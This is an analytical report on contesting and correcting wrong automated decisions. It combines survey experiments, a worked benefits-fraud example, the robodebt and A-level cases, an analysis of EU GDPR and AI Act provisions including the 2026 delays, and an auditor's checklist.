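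Participants rated the procedure fairer with either kind of appeal than with none, and they rated the two kinds about equally fair. The employee's involvement in the first decision made no detectable difference. Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of Kim's ability to express a view rose from −1.84 to −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose less, from −1.69 to −1.21 with the first kind and −1.30 with the second.

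The two appeals were modelled on an earlier experiment by Lyons and colleagues, published in 2022, which compared kinds of review. Rejected borrowers in that experiment cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out, according to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

People generally prefer human reviewers when they have to choose. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found in an online study that this preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. They attribute this to people expecting a human to be easier to influence. This is a reason for caution, because a reviewer whom an innocent claimant can persuade may also give way to a guilty one who argues well.

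A later experiment found more evidence in favour of human involvement than the loan study had. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more capable and more benevolent than the system alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair.

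Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether people value appeals for correcting errors. They asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. Offering human re-review after a rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points, while cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised it by about 28 points.

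If appeals mattered to job seekers only for correcting errors, they should be worth about three times as much when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. But the value of the appeal did not rise, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 5 percentage points across that range. They conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. The job seekers may instead have counted the attractive features in the two lists they were comparing, without working out how those features interact. They also had no information about how often appeals succeeded.

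An appeals process could make people feel better about a system while overturning almost none of its decisions. A deployer has to count its corrections to know whether it is fixing its mistakes, because a satisfaction survey can't show this.

### From 198 wrong decisions to 14 corrections

In the screening example, the benefits office wrongly flagged 198 innocent people. Suppose that half of them understand the notice, a fifth of those object, and 70% of the objections succeed. Then 99 people understand the notice, about 20 object, and about 14 have the decision corrected, which leaves about 184 still on the list.

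These rates are invented, but they make it possible to compare improvements. In each row below except the last, one step works perfectly and the others are unchanged. In the last row, the office reviews every flagged case without waiting for an objection.

| Change to the process | Innocent people put right |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Every objection by an innocent person succeeds | 20 |
| Everyone understands the notice | 28 |
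| Everyone who understands the notice objects | 69 |
| The office reviews every flagged case | 139 |

A perfect reviewer would help only six more people. Making it easier to object, for example with a pre-filled form or a free adviser, would help far more. Reviewing every flagged case would help the most because it removes two steps at which people drop out. It would also take the most work, since the office would have to examine all 296 cases. The estimate that it would help 139 people is probably optimistic, because some objections succeed only when the claimant supplies evidence. If reviews without such evidence cleared only 35% of the innocent people, they would still help 69.

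The number of successful objections is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. If the 98 guilty people on the list object at the same rate as the innocent, and all their objections fail, the office receives about 30 objections and reverses 14 decisions, a reversal rate of 47%. If no guilty person objects, the reversal rate is 70%. The list is the same in both cases, and 67% of the people on it are innocent.

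The office could also divide the 14 reversals by all 10,000 people screened and announce that it had reversed only 0.14% of its decisions. None of these figures measures the system's error rate, because people choose whether to object and reviewers also make mistakes. The Digital Services Act sensibly requires platforms to report complaints and reversals as well as indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. To estimate an error rate, the office would have to randomly check people it had not flagged as well as those on its list.

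### What a remedy has to repair

A successful objection should first produce a new decision. In the bakery example, the office restores the claimant's benefits and pays what it withheld. But the wrong wages are still in the tax agency's records, so the program may flag her again next month. If the office has also sent its fraud finding to a housing agency, that copy needs correcting too. The office can make these corrections only if it has recorded where its data came from and where it sent its results. Planning such a record before launch is easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

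She may also have paid a penalty for late rent or borrowed money at high interest while the payments were stopped. As *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* notes, correcting a classification does not necessarily undo the harm caused by the original mistake. Compensation can cover some of these losses. Continuing the payments until the review ends would prevent many of them, though the office might not recover the money from people who turn out to be guilty.

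Some computer scientists use "recourse" to mean something weaker. Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that lists the changes a person could make to get a different prediction from a model. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant to pay off a credit card and apply again. This advice assumes the first decision was correct, so it doesn't help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt.

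A fault in one case may also exist in others. For four years, Australia used an automated system, now known as robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people notices of supposed debts. The government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debts. A tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, yet the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

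A better procedure would require a search for similar cases whenever a review finds a fault that may also affect other people. After the bakery error, the office could look for other claimants whose wages the tax agency had matched to the wrong person. It should then correct those cases without asking each claimant to object.

### When appeals leave a faulty system in place

Robodebt illustrates the wider objection that individual appeals help the people who use them and may leave everyone else with the same bad system. Psyche adds that wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal. Suppose half of the 198 innocent people are better off, and that among those who understand the notice, 30% of the better-off people object, compared with 10% of the poorer ones. The better-off group then gets about 10 of the 14 corrections, so the appeals process makes the result unequal even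 though the program treated both groups equally badly.

In the benefits example, correcting a richer claimant's case takes nothing from a poorer claimant, but when students compete for university places, correcting one student's grade can take a place from another. In 2020, the UK cancelled A-level exams, which decide university entrance, because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered almost 40% of the proposed grades.

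Psyche argues that if the model had favoured wealthier schools, as critics alleged, individual appeals would probably have put poorer students even further behind. Wealthier students would probably have challenged more of the grades that were too low, and nobody would have challenged a grade that was too high. Some wealthy parents might even have persuaded a reviewer to raise a grade that was already correct. Psyche instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated system, which an ombudsman or compulsory audits would enforce.

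Alfrink proposes letting people dispute the system itself. His thesis defines contestability as a system's openness and responsiveness to dispute. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that the underlying framework lists five features of a system and six development practices. The features include built-in safeguards, controls over automated decisions, ways to request human intervention and tools for outside scrutiny. One practice is an "agonistic" approach to development, which treats disagreement about a system as legitimate and makes it part of the design process.

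Alfrink notes that Amsterdam's camera cars may lead to unwarranted fines more often for parents dropping children at school and couriers unloading parcels than for other drivers. An ordinary appeal lets a courier contest each fine separately. If couriers could dispute the system itself, they could ask the city to change how it recognises unloading, and a single success would also help drivers who had never complained.

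Disputing a system takes time and knowledge too, so this answer doesn't remove the advantage of the better-off. Yurrita and colleagues also point out that Alfrink's framework and the one by Lyons and colleagues rest on theoretical claims, with little evidence about what affected people need. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them about a system that Amsterdam had planned but not deployed to detect illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees wanted help from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what. Groups could share the work of a dispute, but somebody would have to organise them.

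Automatic redress relieves affected people of even that work. In its response to the Australian consultation, a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG argued that the burden should not fall only on victims, and that organisations should look for harm themselves and address it. The A-level case ended in much this way when, days after students received their results, the government and Ofqual replaced the adjusted grades with teachers' grades wherever these were higher. Students who would never have appealed also benefited. But the change did not correct any grades that the model had set too high or any mistakes the teachers had made.

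An organisation can automatically correct only the errors it can find. A benefits office might notice that two women with the same name share a wage record, but it may need the claimant to say that she never worked at a bakery listed there. The office also has a reason not to look hard, since every error it finds may cost it money. Somebody outside the office would therefore have to check that it was searching, and claimants would still need a way to object to errors it missed.

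## What the law requires and who has taken up the principle

European lawmakers have adopted parts of redress by design but have rarely used the phrase. People in the EU can already contest some automated decisions. The newer AI Act adds ways to complain and to ask for an explanation, but it mostly leaves correction to other laws.

### Where the phrase appears

After the HLEG's checklist, the main use of the phrase with official standing comes from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI and big data. In its *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper*, from June 2020, SHERPA asked for an effective complaint and redress mechanism, possibly with the power to stop the use of a technology. It also recommended "ethics by design" but did not connect the two ideas.

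SHERPA's recommendations for a mandatory EU framework include "complaint and redress-by-design mechanisms". This is one line, with no definition, in a list that also proposes a European agency for AI and limits on lethal autonomous weapons. A legislator who agreed with it would still have had to work out what to require. The AI Act doesn't contain the phrase.

### The right to contest under the GDPR

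The strongest existing right, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), predates the HLEG. It has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it.

Article 22(3) requires safeguards for automated decisions based on a contract or consent, although Fanni and colleagues treat these safeguards as voluntary. In the passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, the organisation "shall implement suitable measures", including "at least" the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

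The organisation chooses how to meet the duty. Lyons and colleagues point out that Article 22(3) of the GDPR offers no guidance on designing a system that people can contest. But Article 25 requires organisations to build in protection for people's rights when they decide how to process data. Together, the two articles arguably already require a form of redress by design, at least for decisions within Article 22. The duty falls on whoever decides how and why to use the data, normally the deployer, so a provider can still sell a system that makes contesting difficult.

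The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR excludes many cases. The article doesn't apply if a benefits officer properly considers each flag before stopping a payment, but it probably does if the officer approves every flag unread. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that a provider and deployer can fulfil the AI Act's oversight duties and still produce a decision that counts as automated under the GDPR.

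The EU's Court of Justice has also closed a loophole in the article by interpreting "decision" broadly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) cites a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the court held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could say it only calculated a number, while the lender could say a human made the choice.

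Article 22(3) also often doesn't protect benefits claimants, because it doesn't cover decisions that a law authorises, and public offices usually act under a statute. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list them. A claimant's right to a new decision will therefore usually come from national rules on administrative appeals.

Even where Article 22(3) applies, it guarantees only the right to challenge a decision. The organisation must normally respond within a month, but the reviewer may uphold the decision. The GDPR's separate right to correct inaccurate data is sometimes more useful. In the bakery example, the tax agency would have to correct the false wage record and tell everyone it had sent the record to, unless telling them proved impossible or disproportionate. Showing that a fraud prediction is "inaccurate data" is harder than proving a wage wrong,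 because a 30% risk score can be correct even if the person is innocent.

These rights may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposed the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among member states dropped it. The member states agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with Parliament. Article 22 keeps its original wording in the meantime.

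### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act imposed duties on providers and deployers but gave affected people no rights. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), by Nathalie Smuha and colleagues, objected that individuals could neither contest a decision nor seek redress under the proposal. Parliament later added rights to complain and to receive an explanation, which became Articles 85 and 86.

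Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems. During the negotiations, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, called the draft complaint right too limited. They wanted associations and public bodies to be able to complain as well, even without an identifiable victim. The final wording is broad enough to allow much of this.

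Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). It doesn't require the authority to rule on the complainant's case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores a complaint for three months.

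The authority can order a system that breaks the rules to be changed or withdrawn. Under Article 82, it can also require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. This fits the central claim of redress by design, that people can be wronged even when a system works as intended. But an order to change the system doesn't reverse decisions the system has already influenced.

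Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which an officer has the final say. The claimant in the bakery example could learn that a program flagged her and that the wages were the reason.

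Neither article entitles her to a new decision. Article 86 doesn't even require anyone to listen to her response to the explanation. She has to use the explanation in a procedure that another law provides.

The rental applicant in the landlord example isn't covered, because the relevant list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes areas such as public benefits, recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not private tenant screening. A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only performs, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes this as a self-assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, such as fraud classifiers.

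Penalties for refusing an explanation are uncertain. The Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover omits Article 86, so member states have to set the penalty. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes an exception for certain systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can fine operators of these systems for breaching any applicable provision. A benefits office that bought its fraud program from an outside company would remain under national enforcement.

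The Act comes closest to redress by design in its rules for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to keep logs and to let a human overseer disregard or reverse an output. Before first use, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for complaints. These duties come early enough to influence the design, but deployers don't have to meet them yet.

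### What the 2026 delay did to the right to an explanation

The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, so both articles formally apply now.

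Article 86 may nevertheless have nothing to apply to, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that if lawmakers had wanted to delay the right, they could have listed it among the postponed provisions.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle for the claimant. It exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Deployers are operators, and every Annex III system in use in December 2026 reached the market before December 2027. Taken literally, the rule therefore suspends Article 86 for all those systems. The claimant can answer that the Omnibus's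 explanatory recital justifies the rule partly by providers' need for time, whereas Article 86 binds deployers. But the same recital lets systems with an unchanged design stay on sale and go into service "without any additional obligations". The literal reading seems stronger, though the Omnibus doesn't expressly settle the conflict. Until a court decides, a person who wants an explanation of a fully automated decision should also rely on the GDPR. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice held that such a person can obtain an explanation of how the organisation actually used their data.

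The delay matters more for someone whose case an officer decided with a program's help. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, but the Omnibus deal gave that duty new dates too, according to Digital Policy Alert. Even if the right to an explanation applies today, a claimant who hasn't been told about the system may not know to ask for one.

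In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. The final text supports her concern, because a provider that has sold one unit of a model by the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits office could have more than three and a half years left to comply.

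Brussels campaigners and a Green member of Parliament also warned Soares that the deadline encourages companies to release risky systems early. The exemption could also make it cheaper for a provider to leave a fault in place, because fixing it may require redesigning the system, and a significant redesign makes the whole Act apply.

### Compensation

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability.

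A patient injured by a defective diagnostic program may therefore have a claim, but someone who loses three months of benefits doesn't. The directive also requires a defect. If some wrong answers are normal for a sound statistical system, as Corea and colleagues argue, a person who receives one may be unable to show that the product was defective.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover some of the missing harms. The Mozilla Foundation welcomed that it covered discrimination and privacy but criticised it for leaving out harm to groups and society. Victims would still have had to show fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

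The GDPR allows compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of its rules. If the benefits office unlawfully used the false wage record, the claimant might recover the penalty for her late rent. If the office broke no data protection rule, she would need a claim under national law.

Groups can sometimes share the cost of a case. The AI Act now falls under the EU's rules on collective actions, but those rules only protect consumers against traders. Equinet and ENNHRI objected to this restriction before the Act passed. It probably excludes benefits claimants and may exclude job applicants, two of the groups most exposed to these systems.

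### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK government made "contestability and redress" one of five principles in its 2023 white paper on AI, but gave the principles no statutory force and left existing regulators to apply them. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) quotes the expectation that guidance should "clarify existing 'formal' routes of redress". Such guidance would help people find existing routes without creating new ones.

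Britain's enforceable right is also in data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more fully automated decisions than before, but requires organisations to let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest significant decisions. These safeguards extend to decisions that a statute authorises, where British claimants have a clearer right than those in the EU.

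Australia's contestability principle, whose consultation Lyons and colleagues studied, is still voluntary. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including a way for affected people to challenge decisions, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. Relying on those laws requires considerable trust, because they took years to stop the unlawful robodebt system.

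### Were the guidelines "ethics washing"?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the HLEG, called the process "ethics washing" as soon as the group published its guidelines. The term means displaying ethical concern to delay or avoid binding rules. Metzinger objected that industry dominated the group and that the group had softened the "red lines" he had helped draft, including those against lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

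Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, argued that voluntary ethics could not replace enforceable human rights law. Michael Veale, a scholar of technology law, thought the group's later policy recommendations paid too little attention to power, especially the power of companies that control digital infrastructure. Giving people a form to appeal decisions does little to address that power.

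Defenders can reply that the voluntary texts prepared the way for the binding law, which is persuasive for much of the AI Act. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Individual safeguards in the era of AI*, credit the group with drawing up Europe's original regulatory roadmap. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, all of which appeared in the guidelines. The Act also bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but it doesn't cover military AI.

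The reply is weak when applied to redress. Article 22 of the GDPR existed before the group did, and the Commission's 2021 proposal, written after the guidelines and the checklist, gave affected people no right to complain or to get an explanation. Parliament added those rights after outside criticism. The Act's preamble lists the group's seven principles and explains all but accountability, the principle under which the checklist asks about redress by design. Article 95 of the Act keeps a role for the ethics guidelines, but only as material for voluntary codes of conduct.

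Someone who receives a wrong decision from an AI system in December 2026 has gained very little from the HLEG's work on redress. Metzinger's charge is partly about motive, though, and this doesn't prove that anyone meant the guidelines as a delaying tactic.

### Questions for an auditor

A deployer could meet several of these legal duties with a web form and a reviewer who rejects every objection. An auditor should therefore follow real cases through the process and submit test objections to decisions known to be wrong.

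| Question | Evidence of a working mechanism | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deployer test the process before launch? | Dated tests on realistic cases, with changes to the system afterwards | A complaints policy written after the first scandal |
| Can people tell what to dispute? | Letters that name the facts used, the deadline and the place to object | A general privacy notice |
| Can the reviewer change the result? | Written authority, enough time per case and examples of new decisions | The reviewer only checks that the program ran correctly |
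| What happens to the test objections? | The reviewer corrects most of them while a correction still helps | Long delays, or rejections with identical wording |
| Does a correction reach every copy? | The person's record is right at other agencies and in next month's run | The program flags the same person again |
| Does one fault lead to a search for others? | The deployer finds and repays people who never objected | Each person has to prove the same fault separately |
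| Who checks uncontested decisions? | Regular random samples, including cases the system did not flag | The deployer treats a lack of complaints as proof of accuracy |
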